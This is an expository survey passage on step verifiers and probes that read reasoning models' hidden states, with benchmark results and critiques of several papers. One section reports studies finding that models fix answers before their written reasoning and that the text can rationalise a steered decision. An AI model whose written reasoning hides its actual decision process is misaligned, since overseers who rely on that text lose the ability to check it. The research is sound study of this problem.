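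Careful labelling is also slow. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built from recent open-ended mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human work. Many benchmarks therefore use language models for part of the work. In PRMBench, GPT-4o wrote the errors, and people checked only a sample. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, two language models first label every step. People then spot-check the solutions where the two sets of labels match and review the others more closely.

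Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a correct label than agreement between two experts, because models can share mistakes. Repeated checks by a single judge did so in the labelling experiment described earlier. If similar models label the training and test data, a verifier that has learned their shared mistakes will score well for repeating them.

### Beyond mathematics

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben to measure how well verifiers work in other subjects. It contains 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning, in which people marked the first error. The scores below are F1, calculated as on ProcessBench. The three general models at the bottom reasoned at length before answering.

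| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 73.6 | 28.8 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Part of the drop occurs because solutions in LSR-Ben are longer, averaging 13.7 steps compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, which makes it harder to name exactly the right step. But the two PRMs trained on mathematics lose 41 and 47 points, while the general models lose 20 to 24. The four best PRMs also missed 67% of the errors that came from false background knowledge, compared with 29% for the four best general models. Training on step labels from mathematics evidently does not teach a model the facts it needs to check a claim about biology.

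Training on other subjects helps a little. VersaPRM, whose training data covers several subjects, beats the 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM on LSR-Ben but does much worse on ProcessBench. The PDDL model from *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), trained on data from planning problems, beats the mathematics PRM of the same size by 2.3 points on LSR-Ben. This shows that training on plans can carry over slightly to science and logic. It doesn't show that a mathematics verifier can judge a plan.

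There is some direct evidence that step verifiers trained on mathematics can transfer to agent tasks. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained GPRM only on mathematics, then tested it on failed runs of agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator, shop online or answer research questions. The 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest faulty step in 54.0% of runs, compared with 45.0% for a debugging system built on GPT-4.1 and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction. The researchers left open whether using GPRM during a run would help agents complete more tasks.

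Evidence on code is thinner. ThinkPRM did better than a classifier on programming questions, but that experiment measured how well it chose final solutions, not how well it detected faulty steps. What counts as a faulty step is also less clear when an agent edits software. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) includes defects such as repeated steps and needlessly long chains of actions, which waste effort without being false. Two annotators marked 200 runs, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.77 for the seven defects with published figures. A verifier trained to recognise invalid mathematics may not flag a repeated step, and one trained on value would flag it only if the repetition made success less likely.

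## What is lost when reasoning is written out as text?

Every verifier in those tests read only the problem and the written solution. Reading the generator's internal states instead is worthwhile only if the text leaves out something a verifier needs. For an ordinary transformer, there is a good argument that the text leaves out nothing.

### Recomputing the internal states

A transformer carries nothing from one token to the next except the text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard, and who may add one word before each reset. Most software stores some intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid repeating work, but Levy and colleagues point out that this cache contains only what the model could recompute from the tokens.

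Anyone who has the prompt, the written tokens and the model's weights (its learned parameters) can recompute every hidden state, attention weight and next-token score. This works even when the model drew its tokens at random, because the text records the result of each draw. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the work of computers that run language models for other people, recomputes all the hidden states in a single pass rather than token by token, because the checker already has the whole text.

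The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. According to *DiFR* (2025), an exact match requires the same model, software and device, plus routines that always add in the same order.

Rounding matters much more when a model writes a new text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models always took the most probable token but ran on different hardware setups. On essentially every problem, their texts diverged within about 100 tokens, because a tiny difference changed which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chose. Recomputing the states of a finished text avoids this problem because the tokens are already fixed,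 so only the small rounding differences remain.

Shannon's information theory makes the argument precise. It measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another for a reader with unlimited computing power. Let Y be a label, such as whether a step is valid, let S be the text and let H be the internal states. With fixed weights, each text produces exactly one set of states, so

I(H; Y) ≤ I(S; Y),

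where I is the mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality, which holds because processing data cannot add information to it. An internal-state verifier therefore has no information about a step's validity, or about a prefix's value, that the text lacks for a reader with the weights.

The hidden states do not lose anything from the text either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different texts different hidden states at the last token. The proof considers the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights:

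1. The function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For any two texts, there are weights that give them different states, so the function is not zero everywhere.
3. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two texts the same state.
4. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move weights from a spread-out random distribution into a set with no volume in a finite number of steps.

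Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in real models and found no pair with the same hidden state. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a text from its hidden states by trying possible tokens at each position until the computed state matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the states at every position. The last state alone also identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of decoding it to future work.

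The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no shared states at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits. Apart from such rounding, the text and the hidden states contain the same information about any label.

### Usable information

A reader with limited computing power may still find the hidden states much easier to use than the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with intercepted enemy messages. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, but it is nearly useless to everyone else. Decryption therefore adds usable information, even though it cannot add Shannon information under the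 data processing inequality.

Their definition starts with V, the family of predictors that the reader is able to run. The remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing an input X is

H_V(Y given X) = the lowest average of −log f(Y given X) that any predictor f in V achieves,

and the usable information is the amount by which X lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information.

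Suppose half of all prefixes lead to a correct answer, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. One reader's best predictor is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it has extracted 0.28 bits. Another reader's best predictor is right 60% of the time, always gives 60% confidence, and has extracted only 0.03 bits, even though both inputs might contain the same Shannon information.

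A reader with the generator's weights can run the generator over the text and apply a probe to the resulting internal states, so the text is as useful to this reader as the states, apart from the compute needed to run the model. A reader without the weights would have to learn to imitate the generator's calculations. This could be very hard, so the text can be less useful to this reader than the states.

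How much is lost depends on what the outside reader can do. Xu and colleagues show that enlarging V never increases the remaining uncertainty, so an advantage over a small text verifier may disappear against a larger one. An outside reader can also calculate things that the generator did not. Anyone who can multiply can see that the baker's 6 × 8 = 46 is false, and seeing the generator's weights would not help. Prefix value, by contrast, depends on the generator.

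The most relevant quantity for verification is how much the internal states help a reader that already has the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls the general version usable conditional information. In this case it is

H_V(Y given S) − H_V(Y given S and H).

Measuring it requires a text verifier as the baseline, and a weak baseline makes the states look more valuable than they are.

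### Can one text hide two ways of reasoning?

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* that text verifiers face a more basic problem: different internal processes can produce the same text and therefore earn the same reward. They call this textual reward aliasing and use it to argue for the Attention Process Reward Model, which scores hidden states and attention weights.

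Their argument starts from the fact that different attention weights can produce the same output. An attention layer calculates AV, where A contains the attention weights and V now stands for the vectors that the layer mixes. If three earlier positions hold the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an average of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Han and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist whenever the text is long enough compared with the length of the vectors. If each vector has 128 numbers, 130 tokens are enough.

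The model calculates its attention weights, A, from the text, so one set of model weights reading one text produces only one A. Someone could write down the proof's alternative matrix, but this model would not produce it from this text. Even if an engineer put that matrix into the layer, AV would be the same, so every later layer would receive the same input and the answer would not change. The proof therefore does not show that the same text can come from different internal processes.

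Two models, or one model before and after further training, might write the same solution steps from different internal states, which is a form of aliasing. A verifier that reads only the text would give both copies the same score. That score would be correct as a measure of whether the steps are valid, but it may be wrong as a measure of value, meaning how likely each model is to reach the right answer from there.

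Han and colleagues state that a model's internal states provide information about the quality of its reasoning beyond what the prompt and existing reward signals provide. Their proof shows only that this extra information is at least zero, which is true of any measurement. If the existing signals include the full text, the extra information is exactly zero in Shannon's sense, because the text and the model's weights determine the internal states.

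Their evidence that the amount is above zero comes from an experiment in which a language model, GLM-5.1, rated the reasoning in 1,200 solutions from each of two generators on a scale from 0 to 10. They first predicted the ratings from the problem, whether the final answer was correct, and the logarithm of the solution's length. Adding their model's score as a predictor raised R², the share of the variation in ratings that the prediction explains, by 0.017 for the larger generator and 0.021 for the smaller one.

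These gains are small partly because there was little variation left to explain. The reported partial correlations, 0.33 and 0.32, imply that the other predictors already explained roughly 85% and 79% of the variation. The new score explained about a tenth of the rest, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0033).

But correctness and length capture little of what is in a solution. A count of repeated sentences, which a text verifier could make, might also have improved the prediction. GLM-5.1 based its ratings only on the problem, the reference answer and the written solution, so a text verifier with the reference answer would have had the same information. The experiment shows that a small model can extract some information about quality from internal states, but not that the text had lost that information.

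### The tokens that the generator did not write

The text shows only the tokens the generator sampled, not the probabilities of the alternatives. Step 4 of the x + 1/x solution, for example, begins to expand two fifth powers. A reader can't tell from the text whether the generator had a 90% chance of taking this route, or had only a 10% chance and would more likely have chosen a simple multiplication. Someone with the model's weights could recompute these probabilities, but an outside verifier has to guess them.

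Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tested whether such choices matter and whether the internal states distinguish good ones from bad ones. They took 500 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each problem, they picked a position where the model was especially uncertain about the next token. They tried every token with a probability of at least 1%, about five per position, and sampled 128 rollouts after each.

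The best and worst tokens at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points in success rate on average. Part of this gap, possibly most of it, is sampling noise. Five equally good tokens with a true success rate of 50% would show an average gap of about 10 points after 128 rollouts each, although the noise is smaller when success rates are near 0 or 100%. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which the tokens at a position were equally good. In every simulation, success rates varied less than in the real data, so some of the differences are real. The true average gap must be below 7.3 points, because picking the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates exaggerates it.

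The researchers next trained linear probes to predict which tokens would have higher success rates. They scored each probe on pairs of tokens at the same position whose measured success rates differed by at least 8 points. The score is an AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance.

| What ranked the tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| The generator's own probability for each token | 50.9 |
| A probe on the token's input vector alone | 52.2 |
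| A probe on hidden states (layer 20) | 56.6 |
| A probe on attention outputs (layer 11) | 56.8 |
| A probe on the outputs of a feed-forward block (layer 9) | 58.7 |

The generator's preferences barely predicted which token would lead to a correct answer. The probes predicted this better, but still only weakly. Each probe in the lower three rows is the best of 224 combinations of layer and number of inputs, which slightly inflates its score. Noise in the measured success rates has the opposite effect, because it puts some pairs in the wrong order and lowers the highest score that any probe could reach.

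At positions where the model was less uncertain, two numbers from layer 17 still scored 57.3, compared with 54.9 for the generator's own probabilities. The four numbers that the layer-9 probe had used most often scored only 47.6, which is below chance. Two larger models had best scores of about 62 on the original kind of position, so the signal is not limited to one model.

For most of these tests, the researchers added each candidate token to the prefix and read the states at that token. A finished solution has no states for the tokens the generator did not choose, so a verifier would need extra computation to get them. In another test, the researchers combined the state before the choice with the vector the model uses to score each token. One probe on this combination scored 59.2, which suggests that some information about the alternatives is present before the generator tries any of them.

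Using a probe to choose tokens seemed to improve accuracy. On 100 problems not used to train it, the probe picked the next token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution. Accuracy rose from 50.2% with ordinary sampling to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Picking at random from the same plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so less than two-thirds of the gain clearly depends on the probe's ranking.

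### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A generator's internal states may settle on an answer long before its text states one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually require several steps of reasoning.

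Researchers cut each model's reasoning at many points and predicted its final answer in three ways. A probe read the hidden states up to the cut. In forced answering, the model had to choose an option immediately. A monitor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, that text supported.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. A value near zero means new text helped both about equally.

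| Generator | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The lag is therefore smaller on harder questions, but for GPT-OSS it does not disappear. Model size also matters. On MMLU, the probe's early accuracy was highest for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. A small model may need to reason through questions that a large one can answer from memory.

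In one example, a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% probability to one option as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish.

The text of these responses differed in one way. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations occurred in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. A text verifier could use the absence of such remarks as a weak sign that the answer is already settled.

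Comparison with the monitor shows what the text reveals but understates what an outside reader could predict. Boppana and colleagues let the monitor answer "N/A" so that it would not work out the answer from its own knowledge. Without this option, a strong model could answer many MMLU questions itself and would often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the question alone. None of the three methods tests such a reader. Forced answering needs only the text and the weights, so when it succeeds, it recomputes what the text does not state.

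Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar lag when models decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction reversed the model's behaviour in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. The early signal therefore influences the decision.

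This evidence matters most for the safety argument for process supervision, which assumes that the written steps are the model's reasoning. It matters less for checking the solution. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* predicts which answer the generator will give, but a verifier still has to determine whether that answer is right. The validity of each written step also doesn't depend on how early the probe can predict the answer.

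### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a model does some of its intermediate work without writing tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a common design in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, repeats this a set number of times, and then returns to ordinary text. Each vector fed back is called a "continuous thought".

The recomputability argument still applies to this design, because the prompt and the weights determine every continuous thought. It fails for *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), where the model draws each thought at random from a Gaussian distribution. Unlike randomly drawn tokens, these thoughts don't appear in the text. Two runs can reach the same written answer through different thoughts, so real aliasing is possible, and even a reader with the weights cannot recover the thoughts unless the system stored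 the vectors.

With either design, a text verifier has no intermediate steps to read and can judge only the text that follows, which may be just the final answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that existing PRMs cannot score latent thoughts and introduces a separate reward model trained on the vectors. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) reports that researchers still evaluate latent reasoning mainly by its final answers or by translating it into words afterwards. They often cannot tell whether the vectors contain structured reasoning or merely correlate with the right answer.

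How much this will matter depends on whether developers widely adopt latent reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes this as an open question for the most advanced models. Writing tokens discards a lot of information at each step, which gives developers a reason to switch. But models learn to reason in natural language from their pretraining text, and getting them to reason in another form would probably take a lot of further training.

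In *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation*, Bitan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) built a process reward model for latent reasoning and applied it to translating programs between different systems for running code on many processors at once. Their generator, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, goes through 12 latent steps before it writes any code. At each step, the system makes seven copies of the current hidden state and adds random noise to each. A 7-billion-parameter scorer rates the copies and the original, and the generator continues from the highest-rated one.

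The scorer is a different model from the generator, so it needs an adapter to convert the generator's 8,192-number vectors into the 3,584-number vectors it takes as input. To train the scorer, Bitan and colleagues had the generator write complete programs from both noisy and unchanged states. They graded the programs on whether they compiled, ran and behaved correctly, and on softer measures such as a language model's assessment. The scorer learned to predict the average grade, which makes it a value model for prefixes that contain no words.

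The test set has 76 translation tasks. A translation counts as a success only if it compiles, runs and passes every check on its behaviour. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| How the generator reasoned | Successful translations |
|---|---|
| No latent reasoning | 14.6% |
| Latent reasoning, no added noise | 32.9% |
| Latent reasoning, branches chosen at random | 27.3% |
| Latent reasoning, branches chosen by the scorer | 42.1% |

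The scorer improved on plain latent reasoning by 9.2 points, or about seven tasks (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 15.8). The gain was similar when the generator had three attempts to repair its code. Random choices did worse than adding no noise, so the scorer must be avoiding many harmful changes.

It is less good at finding the best branch. On 500 separate choices, it picked the best branch 36.3% of the time, compared with 32.1% for random selection. It picked a branch at least as good as the original 79.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for random selection. Its weakness may come from training on grades averaged over several branches, which do not directly teach it to tell those branches apart. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* similarly found that scoring each thought in isolation worked poorly because the reward model never compared the candidates at the same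 step.

The choice of training labels also made a large difference. When Bitan and colleagues trained the scorer only on whether programs compiled, ran and passed their checks, success fell to 26.8%, below the rate with no scorer. Training it only on the softer measures gave 29.4%. Reading internal states removed the need for written steps, but the scorer still depended on the quality of its labels, as text verifiers do.

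## How can a verifier read the generator's internal states?

When the generator writes its reasoning as text, verifiers that read its internal states are usually small, with fewer than 10 million trained parameters. The generator has already processed the problem and the solution, so the verifier only has to extract a judgement from the resulting internal states. Bitan and colleagues used a much larger scorer, with 7 billion parameters, to read latent reasoning. A verifier's designers choose which tokens and layers it reads and which labels it learns from, and these choices determine whether it can judge unfinished reasoning.

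### Probes at intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then check it or try another method, so one solution can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer is right.

The researchers started a new chunk of the model's reasoning at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", then merged chunks until each one contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted that answer and compared it with the correct one to label the chunk. The probe reads only the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. Some probes had a small extra layer of 16 or 32 units, but the probe the researchers selected was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

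Most intermediate answers from these models are right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, 77% of the answers in the MATH training data were right, so a probe could reach a fairly low loss by giving every answer a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied each right answer's term in the cross-entropy loss by w × α, where w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones and α is a constant chosen by experiment. For this model, w is 0.23 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.30. With α = 1, the right answers as a group would count as much as the wrong ones.

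The probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on GSM8K, but only 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. A probe on the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model that writes short solutions, was much worse at predicting whether that model's final answers were right, which may mean that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal.

A system that acts on a probe's scores needs them to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of answers scored around 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores depart from this. It is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar scores, between a group's average score and its share of right answers, with larger groups given more weight. Zhang and colleagues describe the error as below 0.1, but three of their 24 results are 0.13 or 0.14. The others lie between 0.01 and 0.10.

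The probes' calibration did not transfer well to new datasets. When probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained on other datasets and tested on AIME, a set of competition math problems, they still had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81. But their calibration error was 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME.

When the probe's scores are well calibrated, the system can use them to stop the generator early. The probe scores each intermediate answer, and the system returns the first one that scores above a threshold. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 88.6% of problems when it ran to the end. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and solved 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 used 19% fewer with no loss of accuracy. At a similar token count, stopping every solution after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

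Before the generator writes an answer, its hidden states also predict whether the answer will be correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the state at the end of every paragraph to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. These figures are hard to interpret because always predicting "right" could be about as accurate when roughly three-quarters of the answers are right. AUROC, which constant guessing does not improve, also rose towards the end of the chunk. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 only 48 tokens into the reasoning, but cautions that the hidden states do not outperform every reader of the visible text.

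### Comparison with stored examples

In *CLUE* (2025), Liang, Li and colleagues tested whether the signal is clear enough to use without training a probe at all. Their method takes the hidden states of every layer at the start and end of the model's reasoning and subtracts one from the other:

Δh = h_end − h_start.

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the problem's wording and leave the change that the reasoning produced. CLUE averages Δh over 10,000 right solutions to get a success centroid, and over 10,000 wrong ones to get a failure centroid. The distance from a new solution to a centroid C is

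d(Δh, C) = (1/L) × the sum over layers of ‖Δh_l − C_l‖,

where L is the number of layers, the subscript l picks out one layer and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. CLUE classifies the solution as right if the success centroid is closer.

Suppose a model has one layer with a hidden state of two numbers, and the success centroid is (2, 0) and the failure centroid is (0, 1). A solution with Δh = (1.5, 0.5) is 0.71 from the success centroid and 1.58 from the failure centroid, so CLUE accepts it. CLUE chooses among several solutions by ranking them by their distance to the success centroid.

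Majority voting over 64 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator solved 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. Voting among the 16 solutions nearest the success centroid solved 70.0%, a gain of only four problems because the competition has 30. CLUE accepted too many wrong solutions from a 4-billion-parameter generator, rejecting only 51.3% of them while accepting 89.5% of the right ones.

CLUE has no parameters to train, but it still needs 20,000 labelled solutions from the generator it will evaluate. It also needs the state at the end of the reasoning, so it can score only finished reasoning.

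### A score for every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a verifier called SWIFT that reads every layer at every token. It joins all the layers' vectors for token t into one long vector, h_t, and computes a reward and a gate:

r_t = a·h_t + b,

g_t = σ(c·h_t + d).

Here a and c are lists of learned weights, and b and d are learned constants. The gate lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the token counts. The solution's score is the weighted average

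R = (the sum of g_t × r_t) ÷ (the sum of g_t).

If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and −1, their plain average is 0. With gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.45, because the first token gets most of the weight.

SWIFT learns from final-answer labels on eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems. Training applies cross-entropy to σ(R), the score of the whole solution, so a token's reward is only a contribution to that score. One could compute a running average for a prefix, but nothing in the training makes a token's reward measure the quality of its step.

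For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. When it selected one of that model's 64 solutions to each MATH problem, the selected solution was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.2% for a single attempt and 53.4% for selection by the best text reward model. Most of the text reward models were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, but a 7-billion-parameter one that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on such solutions reached only 50.2%. The comparison does not include majority voting.

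### Vectors at step boundaries

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), short for hidden-state reward model, reads far fewer tokens. It splits each solution into steps at blank lines and similar breaks, then takes the last layer's hidden state at the token before each break and at the final token. A ten-step solution becomes a sequence of ten vectors.

A linear layer first reduces each vector to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer then combines information from the vectors for different steps. HSRM averages the results and converts the average into one score. HSRM has 2.1 million parameters for the smallest generator tested and about 3.4 million for the largest.

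HSRM learns from final-answer labels and gives each finished solution one score, rather than scoring individual steps or prefixes. It is therefore an outcome reward model (ORM), although it takes its input step by step.

Its loss compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem. If P is the set of right candidates and N the set of wrong ones, then

L = (1 ÷ (|P| × |N|)) × the sum over all pairs of log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)),

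where |P| and |N| are the sizes of the sets, s_i is the score of a right candidate and s_j the score of a wrong one. Suppose two right candidates score 2.0 and 0.5, and one wrong candidate scores 1.0. There are two pairs:

| Pair | s_i − s_j | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First right candidate and the wrong one | 1.0 | log(1 + e^−1.0) = 0.31 |
| Second right candidate and the wrong one | −0.5 | log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.97 |

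The loss is the average, 0.64. Most of it comes from the second pair, which is in the wrong order. Raising the second right candidate's score to 1.5 would lower the average to 0.39. The loss does not compare the two right candidates, so swapping their scores would not change it.

Adding the same number to all three scores would also leave the loss unchanged. HSRM therefore cannot lower its loss by recognising that a problem is easy and giving every attempt a high score, as a verifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy can. However, its scores are not probabilities, so they would need separate calibration before they could be used to decide when to stop a generator. Problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect are not used in training, because they contain no pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate.

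Li and Zhu tested the pairwise loss on GSM8K with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the generator. HSRM's choice among eight solutions was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 83.9% with cross-entropy, and its within-problem AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.687. On MATH, accuracy was nearly the same with both losses, but the pairwise loss again gave the higher AUROC.

Most of the signal is available at the end of the solution. A version of HSRM that read only the final vector had a within-problem AUROC of 0.691 on GSM8K, compared with 0.714 for the version that read the vector at every boundary. The two versions chose correct solutions almost equally often.

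Li and Zhu also tested Qwen3 in a mode where it deliberates at length before writing a solution. They compared reading the whole text with reading only the solution. Leaving out the deliberation raised within-problem AUROC on MATH from 0.669 to 0.736 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.672 to 0.884 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Li and Zhu suggest that states during deliberation may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Averaging over a long deliberation could also dilute the informative vectors at the end. Under either explanation, good results on finished solutions do not show that HSRM would work on unfinished ones.

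### Scores for each step as it is written

ReProbe, called UHeads in an earlier version of the work, scores each step as soon as the generator finishes it. In the baker's problem, it could score "6 × 8 = 46" before the generator began step 2. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) tried two kinds of input for ReProbe. One is every layer's attention weights on the five preceding tokens, together with the generator's highest next-token scores. The other is every layer's hidden states.

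The probe first reduces each token's input to 512 numbers. A one-layer transformer combines the tokens of the step, and the probe averages the result over the step. A small classifier turns this average into a probability that the step is correct. The probe's input includes only the tokens in the current step, so its only information about earlier steps is what the generator's states retain.

To get labels, Ni and colleagues had the generator write three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K. A language model then judged whether each step was logically correct and relevant, which is mainly a test of validity. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 in one version and the generator itself in the other. Both judges saw the correct answer, which the generator had not seen while solving the problem, so the second version does not rely on self-knowledge alone. Training used cross-entropy, weighted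 to compensate for the unequal numbers of correct and incorrect steps.

The table shows how well each version detected wrong steps by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged over eight datasets in mathematics, planning and general knowledge. Random scores gave a PR-AUC of 0.278.

| Input | Labels from | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and next-token scores | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.551 |
| Attention weights and next-token scores | The generator | 0.559 |
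| Hidden states | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.582 |
| Hidden states | The generator | 0.604 |

Hidden states gave better detection, and the generator's own labels worked at least as well as those from the larger model, DeepSeek-R1. But when the probes guided a search that kept the five best partial solutions at each step, hidden states with DeepSeek-R1's labels gave the highest average accuracy, 76.6%. With the generator's labels, hidden states reached 73.2%, less than the 75.5% for attention weights and next-token scores.

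Ni and colleagues also tested a linear probe that scored tokens separately. Its PR-AUC averaged 0.124 lower than the full ReProbe's with DeepSeek-R1's labels. The gap was 0.070 in mathematics and much larger in planning, but the linear probe did slightly better on general-knowledge questions. Combining the tokens of a step therefore seems to matter most for planning.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to save tokens. Its system, STEP, generates many solutions at once and abandons those whose hidden states look unpromising.

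*Internal Value Functions* uses the generator's hidden states to predict the value of a prefix instead of its validity. Internal states are more likely to have an advantage over text in predicting value than in judging validity. The method samples no continuations at inference time, and the paper reports that it matches or outperforms external PRMs with much less computation. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) also estimates value from a generator's internal states, but for reinforcement learning.

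### Which layers and tokens carry the signal

Designers often read the middle or upper layers because a transformer builds its hidden states gradually, with each layer adding its output to the vector it receives. Near the bottom, the vector mostly represents the token itself. To register that 6 × 8 is not 46, the generator has to combine information from several positions, which usually takes several layers. Once the result is in the vector, later layers and probes can read it. The top layers also have to prepare the choice of the next token, and they may overwrite information that does not help with that choice. *CLUE* gives a similar account, in which lower layers preserve wording and upper layers increasingly reflect the model's confidence in its next token.

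Li and Zhu tested HSRM on different layers of four Qwen3 models. Many layers carried some information about whether a GSM8K solution was right, but the best results usually came from the upper part of the network. The final layer was competitive but not always the best. Reading the top four layers together raised within-problem AUROC only from 0.714 to 0.724, a difference within the variation between training runs.

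Guo and colleagues averaged each layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a solution and trained a linear classifier on the averages to predict whether the solution was right. For solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer, although the model solved only about half of the problems.

An average of the lowest layer's vectors mostly records which tokens the solution contains. A classifier that works as well on this average as on vectors from higher layers may be using the solution's wording or the type of problem, both of which a text verifier can also see. Guo and colleagues' test mixed solutions to many problems, so recognising a hard problem would have helped the classifier. Li and Zhu calculated AUROC only between attempts at the same problem, which may be why the upper layers did better in their test.

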